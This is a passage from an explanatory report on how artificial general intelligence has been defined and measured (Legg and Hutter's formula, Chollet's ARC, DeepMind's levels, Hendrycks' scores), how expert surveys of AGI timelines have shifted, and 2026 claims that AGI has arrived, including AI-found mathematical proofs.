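Legg had been working on a far more abstract definition with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game or a job, and includes a reward signal that tells the agent how well it is doing. They turned the sentence into a formula:

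Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
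- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. If the prizes are scaled so that they can't add up to more than 1, a player who guesses at random has V = 1/3, and one who learns to always guess one head has V of about 1/2.

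If the only environments were the coin game, with a complexity of 4 bits, and chess, with 14, for example, the coin game would have a weight of 1/16 and chess 1/16,384. (Both complexities are made up, and the real ones would be much larger.) Deep Blue would score 1 at chess and 0 at the coin game, for a weighted total of about 0.00006. A simple program that learns the coin game but can't play chess would get 1/2 × 1/16, or about 0.03, which is 512 times as much. Legg and Hutter also conclude, in general terms, that a crude learner that can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere is more intelligent than a machine that can only play chess.

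They justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, and 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. If simple worlds get more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will tend to score higher.

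*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This weighting causes a practical problem too, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Nearly all of an agent's score therefore comes from tiny artificial worlds, and anything as complicated as medicine or law counts for almost nothing. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expected the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of only ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

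Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype test that estimates it. By then Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation.

The formula makes no reference to people. Legg and Hutter saw this as an advantage because they could put any agent on the same scale without human prejudice. But no value of Υ corresponds to the human level, and they thought it possible that people would score no higher than some learning programs. The formula therefore defines general problem-solving well but is little help in deciding when machines have caught up with people.

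### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, objected that high scores can come from preparation instead of intelligence. He pointed out that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any one task by building in knowledge about it or providing unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people each play an unfamiliar card game for an hour, and one ends up much better. That person is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, at least for games of that kind. A program that plays better than both after ten million practice games has more skill, but it may have much less intelligence.

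His measure takes account of:

- priors, meaning what the system knew before it started
- experience, meaning how much practice it had
- generalisation difficulty, or how far the new tasks differ from what it practised
- scope, the range of tasks under consideration

A fair test would give people and machines the same starting point, so Chollet designed puzzles that need only the knowledge psychologists think people have at birth or soon after. This includes knowing that objects persist when out of sight, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. His puzzles, known as ARC, use patterns of coloured squares and no words. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a version with small interactive environments and no instructions, which scores players by how many actions they take to solve an environment the first time they see it. A system beats the test when it needs no more actions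 than people do, on average.

Chollet's definition covers the ability to learn things that no one prepared you for, which workers constantly need but the employment test leaves out. It also explains a common complaint about language models. Joscha Bach, who worked on the 2012 roadmap, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet.

However, the definition gives no credit for what a system already knows, and most people who need a doctor care more about what the doctor knows than how quickly the doctor learned it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence as defined. By contrast, it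 finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass easily.

### Levels and test scores

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed replacing the single endpoint with a scale. They rated systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces many of the examples.

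| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% | DALL-E 2, which makes images | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
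| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Systems are compared with skilled adults, which makes the standard much harder to meet than it sounds. A "competent" system must translate as well as a middling translator and write programs as well as a middling programmer, and few people could do both. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues did not require consciousness. They did not require a body either, though they accepted that physical skills make a system more general. They expected a general system to be able to learn new skills, and they wanted tests to use tasks that people value in the real world.

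The scale is useful because it separates performance from generality, which people often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models were broad but not very good at anything. However, the scale has only two levels of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks belong in the test. Google researchers took up that problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the parts of human cognition they think an AGI should match.

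Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, had already gone further by producing a single score with Song and other colleagues. Their paper *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results, and gave each of ten abilities a tenth of the total score.

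| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
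| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in reading, writing and mathematics, but none for storing new memories, because it learned nothing lasting from its conversations. Weighting every ability equally is simple but arbitrary. A machine could score 90% while forgetting everything it was told the day before, even though no employer would consider a person with that condition 90% capable.

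Human tests may also measure something different in a machine. Psychologists can use a short test to predict how a person will do at many other things because human abilities tend to go together. Machine abilities often don't, as Deep Blue showed, so a high score on one ability is weaker evidence about anything the test did not include. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by testing many abilities separately. Their definition leaves out physical skill and does not directly measure whether a system can hold down a job.

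Whether a machine counts as artificial general intelligence can easily depend on the definition. A machine could be better than most professionals at all office work but have no body and need far more practice than a person to learn anything new. It might well satisfy OpenAI's definition, if most valuable work is office work, and it could be an "expert" on DeepMind's scale. But it would fail about a third of Nilsson's jobs and do badly by Chollet's measure.

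### Is general intelligence a sensible goal?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the word "general". He argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. In an online exchange in December 2025 he supported this with a calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images.
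2. A yes-or-no question about images assigns an answer to every one of them, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible questions.
3. The connections in a brain can store only a few quadrillion bits, which limits the number of such questions it could ever learn to answer to about 2 raised to the power of a few quadrillion.
4. That is an unimaginably small share of the total, so people can learn hardly any of the tasks that are possible in principle.

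Chollet had reached a similar conclusion by looking at what people do badly. People navigate easily in two dimensions, with more trouble in three, and not at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but worse than a very simple computer rule at finding the longest one. He compared the mind to the body, since a fit person can run, swim and climb a mountain but could not survive in most of the universe.

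Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This seems right, because nearly all of the questions in LeCun's calculation have completely random answers, and nobody wants a machine that can answer them. LeCun's argument is still a reason not to treat an absolute measure such as Legg and Hutter's as a target, and Chollet calls that kind of AGI "conceptually unsound". But Chollet still thinks people can build systems with the same scope as human intelligence, or a broader one, and Goertzel conceded early on that no real intelligence is fully general. LeCun himself expects machines eventually to surpass people at everything people do well, and he objects mostly to the name.

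Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make a more political criticism in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, which identifies six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Another is that a vague goal encourages bad science, since nobody can say what result would count as failure. A third is that the definitions look neutral but depend on values, since deciding which work is "economically valuable", for example, means deciding whose work matters. The other traps are choosing goals for reasons such as money or fashion, putting off hard decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will do everything, and excluding people outside the field from the choice of goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones and having more people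 help choose them.

The scales and scores are partly an answer to the charge of vagueness. Hendrycks and colleagues also complain that ambiguity about AGI leads to unproductive debates, and anyone can check and dispute their scores. But each group that defines the term precisely defines it differently, which rather supports the point about consensus. Adams and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers needed a common goal to compare results and work together. That argument now looks weak, because the field progressed very quickly without agreeing on one.

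The development of language models is the best defence of the goal. OpenAI trained one model on almost everything, and it turned out to be useful for translation, summaries and programming, though researchers would have had good reasons to build a separate system for each. It was also useful for many tasks that nobody had planned. This shows that aiming at breadth was a productive way to do research, though it doesn't show that AGI is a wise thing to want or settle who should decide.

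### From AGI to superintelligence

Some companies have since adopted a more ambitious term, superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would build superintelligence before anything else. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. In August Altman said AGI was not a very useful term because people defined it in so many ways.

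The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies. Good described an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and Gubrud assumed in 1997 that AGI would lead to superintelligence. Goertzel and his colleagues had always expected this too, and he told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Businesses began to state superintelligence as their aim only later, when some people were saying that AGI had already arrived or was about to.

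Many people now use "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, describes "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant fields. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say AGI today mean either superintelligence or a machine with consciousness, or even a soul. If so, the term has taken on the association with minds that Goertzel wanted to avoid when he rejected "strong AI".

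Superintelligence sets a clearer standard of performance than AGI. People disagree about whether "human level" means the level of an average adult, an educated adult or a skilled professional, but a system that outperforms everyone at a task exceeds all three. The term is no clearer than AGI about how many tasks a system must do that well. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, but it is not generally called a superintelligence.

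## How have experts' forecasts of human-level AI changed?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. They found little difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's, or between new predictions and old ones that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom similarly note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them.

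If so, published predictions did not slump in the early 2000s the way opinion at AI@50 did, probably because people who think human-level AI is a century away rarely publish a date for it. Moravec and Kurzweil kept naming dates in those years while most researchers kept quiet. Surveys are a better guide to opinion because they also reach people who would never volunteer a forecast.

The first surveys after AI@50 were small and mostly reached enthusiasts. Twenty-one people at the 2009 AGI conference gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. So before deep learning's first big success, at least some people interested in the subject expected human-level AI by about mid-century.

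### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" because they feared these would put some people off or associate the survey with one camp.

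| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
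| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on people who attended the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, though only 29 of them replied. Half of those 29 named 2050 or earlier.

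Their answers look far more hopeful than the vote at AI@50, where 82% chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. But they were asked about "most professions", a much easier standard than AI@50's "every aspect of human intelligence", without prompting them to think about consciousness, so nobody can say how much of the difference was a real change of opinion.

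Any real change probably had little to do with deep learning, since AlexNet had only just won the ImageNet contest when the first group received the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and people could choose several. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, while 33% chose methods that were still unknown.

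### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence of change comes from AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These went to researchers who had published at leading conferences in the previous year, and received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

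AI Impacts also used the term HLMI, but for something harder to achieve than what Müller and Bostrom meant by it. Its surveys defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The shared name causes confusion, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, pairs AI Impacts' results with Müller and Bostrom's definition.

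Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Some respondents answered a separate question about when machines would be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | Years ahead | 50% chance for all occupations |
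|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that they come from 1,580 respondents. It gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years ahead, which would be 2059.

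Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, which was most of the 19-year shift since 2016. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but the wider sample does not explain the change, because respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

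AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and training compute grew about 4,000-fold between the surveys of 2016 and 2022, based on the six-month doubling time measured for that period. Yet the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, and the date for the automation of all occupations moved 28 years further away. These forecasts don't fit a revival of expectations that began in 2010. Researchers embraced neural networks soon after 2012, and money followed, but most changed their forecasts only a decade later, once they could talk to a general system themselves.

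The surveys are also a counterexample to the rule that human-level AI is always 25 years away, because the forecast date stayed the same for six years and then moved earlier. If researchers had kept saying "45 years from now", the date would have moved from 2061 to 2069 by 2024.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO, and on average researchers expected these only one year earlier in the second survey. They expected most of the tasks within ten years, so there was little room for a bigger change. Of the 18 tasks in the original 2016 survey, researchers later moved 15 further into the future, which suggests that confidence did not rise steadily.

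### All tasks or all occupations

In every survey, researchers expected machines to master all occupations more than 50 years after mastering all tasks. This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If a machine can do everything a surgeon does, from reading scans to stitching wounds, better and more cheaply than a person, it can do the surgeon's job.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two dates come from different people and the gap does not show that anyone contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions, so something about the questions must have produced such different answers. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused this. They point out that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had first considered four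 jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then had to think of a job that would be among the last for machines to take over.

That last step seems the most likely cause. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a very capable machine. The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain a difference of half a century. People may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as responsibility and trust, although they were asked to ignore any advantage of simply being human.

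In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers from the 2023 survey. People asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Those asked for the chance of it happening within 20 years gave median answers of 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

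The date also depends on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. It gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues calculated that those asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

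Adamczewski suggests treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of the same question and pooling the answers. With some other changes to the method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people have reported the date for tasks, 2047, far more widely than the later date for occupations.

Pooling the answers is a reasonable way to avoid choosing between them, but it doesn't make them consistent. If the question about tasks produced careless answers and the question about occupations produced careful ones, what researchers believe is nearer 2116 than 2073. Some evidence favours the answers about tasks. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years,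 close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 for all occupations.

Researchers also disagree more than a single date can show. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many were nearly certain that machines could do every occupation by 2100, and many others were nearly certain that they could not. The trend is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording of its questions almost the same, and the dates for both tasks and occupations became earlier after 2022.

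### Who answers

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15% responded in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some of which it then excluded. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To guard against this, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid respondents, according to its *FAQ*. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey.

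The staff also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner than others, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. These checks cover traits such as gender and education, and cannot rule out a difference in opinion between otherwise similar people who did and did not reply. At least one prominent sceptic, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But his complaint was about the questions on risk, which have little direct bearing on the dates.

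A bigger gap in the sample is the staff of the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the companies. The surveys therefore probably give a later date than the people building the largest models would. Those people know more about unreleased systems, but their careers and often their shareholdings depend on rapid progress.

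### Dates and methods

Researchers can forecast earlier dates for human-level AI without believing that current methods will achieve it. For a report that AAAI published in 2025, 475 people, most of them academics, answered a survey. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that experts think AGI is far off. Someone who expected a new idea within five years could have given the same answer as someone who expected none for a century.

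Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news outlet Cybernews, in which 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning answered both kinds of question. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% held both views. Only 4% said AGI was impossible, compared with the 41% at AI@50 who answered "never" to a stricter question. The poll supports only this rough contrast, because it was small and Cybernews did not explain clearly how it found respondents.

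Stanford's AI100 panels have been more cautious. The first, in 2016, found no machines with lasting goals of their own and thought that nobody was likely to build one soon. In 2021 a second panel wrote that the field was still far from fully general AI, but saw real progress towards systems that could learn many tasks without extensive retraining. The third panel, in November 2026, attributed the main advances since then to scaling. Each report is a statement agreed on by a small committee, and such statements tend to leave out the boldest members' opinions. The reports also give no probabilities or dates that could be checked against later events.

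### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month, with new questions each time. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

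The organisers defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then for the year this would happen if it did.

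The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047. These years all assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Once the other 20% is included, the experts' answers imply a chance of only about 40% by 2050, and a straight line between their later figures puts even odds at about 2057. (This is rough, because the medians may come from different people.)

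Surprisingly, this date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained more than a year earlier, even though AI Impacts' date was for machines that can also do physical work. One reason may be that LEAP's question is about when a panel will *agree* that AGI exists, and experts who use different standards may take years to agree. LEAP's panel also includes people from outside AI, and its question refers to "every" occupation, wording that seems to produce late dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

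LEAP has the advantage that it can track the same people over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in this round, the panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were small, at a time when AI was improving very quickly.

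The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons look too cautious. Experts were asked when a model would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success. The best horizon at that standard was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. Getting from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Even at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, models would get there in 17 months, in the autumn of 2027. The experts were therefore assuming that progress would slow considerably. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, almost as long as the experts expected by the end of the year.

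### Who underestimated progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company heads promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

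Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect so far on employment or the size of the economy.

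Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP's experts had been closer in 2025, but they disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them thought AI had at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

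An error of 28 years in a survey then less than two years old is a good reason to distrust the survey's other dates, but it doesn't show that the date for HLMI is also 28 years too late. HLMI requires machines to master every task, so its date depends on the tasks they master last, which could be plumbing or surgery. Researchers may have been badly wrong about mathematics and roughly right about those tasks. Most of Todd's other examples are test scores and revenue, which developers work hard to improve. He also has a stake in the result, because he argued in early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030.

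Simon, Minsky and Good made the opposite error and predicted human-level AI decades too early, as did Moravec in 1978. Because experts have erred in both directions, their track record justifies wide error bars but not a general assumption that human-level AI will arrive later than they think. Over the past two years, forecasters who extended recent trends have been more accurate than those who expected progress to return to its older pace.

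The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, was among the most accurate of these, by Todd's assessment. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI companies automating their own research and soon producing superintelligence. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

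In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

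Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's October report on Anthropic shows how uncertain such estimates are. The forecast also assumes that faster research soon leads to mastery of almost everything else, a step that most of the LEAP panel evidently doubts. The scenario has a good record so far on the growth of AI companies and their products, but its prediction of automated research in 2027 has yet to be tested.

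## Has AI surpassed human cognitive abilities?

Two months before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, two executives suggested that AGI was already here. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

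Definitions of AGI differ too much for evidence to settle which is right. It is easier to say whether AI has surpassed people at a particular task. AI is now better than people at some cognitive tasks, including some of the hardest problem-solving in mathematics. It cannot yet do most cognitive work as well as professionals, although the gap is closing fast. It has not surpassed people at everything, and its ability to learn is the most disputed.

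### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman hedged considerably. At the briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross most people's threshold for AGI. In the spring he had put OpenAI at 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, according to R&D World. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

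Huang made the claim with fewer caveats and less explanation. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, after Fridman suggested that an AI able to run a billion-dollar technology company would qualify. Huang was thinking of something like an app that becomes hugely popular for a short time. Geo News (2026) quotes his caveat that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". His September post did not define AGI. It promised 400,000 more GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns that day. The critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Huang was hardly a neutral judge, since Nvidia sells the chips.

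Neither man had named a test, so the AGI Society, which is associated with the AGI conferences, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, psychological tests and many others. The evidence was patchy. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities in these proposals, and the Society concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

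The Society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. OpenAI had just published a solution to a famous mathematical problem, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra had only helped to check it. This distinction matters for the claim that Astra is AGI, but less for whether AI has surpassed people, because an AI still found the solution.

### Mathematics

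Computers have always been better than people at arithmetic, and they have been better at chess since the 1990s. So if "surpass" means being better at some mental tasks, AI did that long ago. In 2026 it also began to solve problems that had stumped the world's best mathematicians, which is much closer to what the field's founders had in mind.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned in passing that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This old conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

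The Navier–Stokes problem followed on 8 September. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. One agent working nonstop would have needed about a hundred years to do the same amount of work.

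Credit for the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that the flow can blow up with no outside force. If Buckmaster is right, the September result is weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas by itself, though the AI would still have completed a proof that nobody else had finished.

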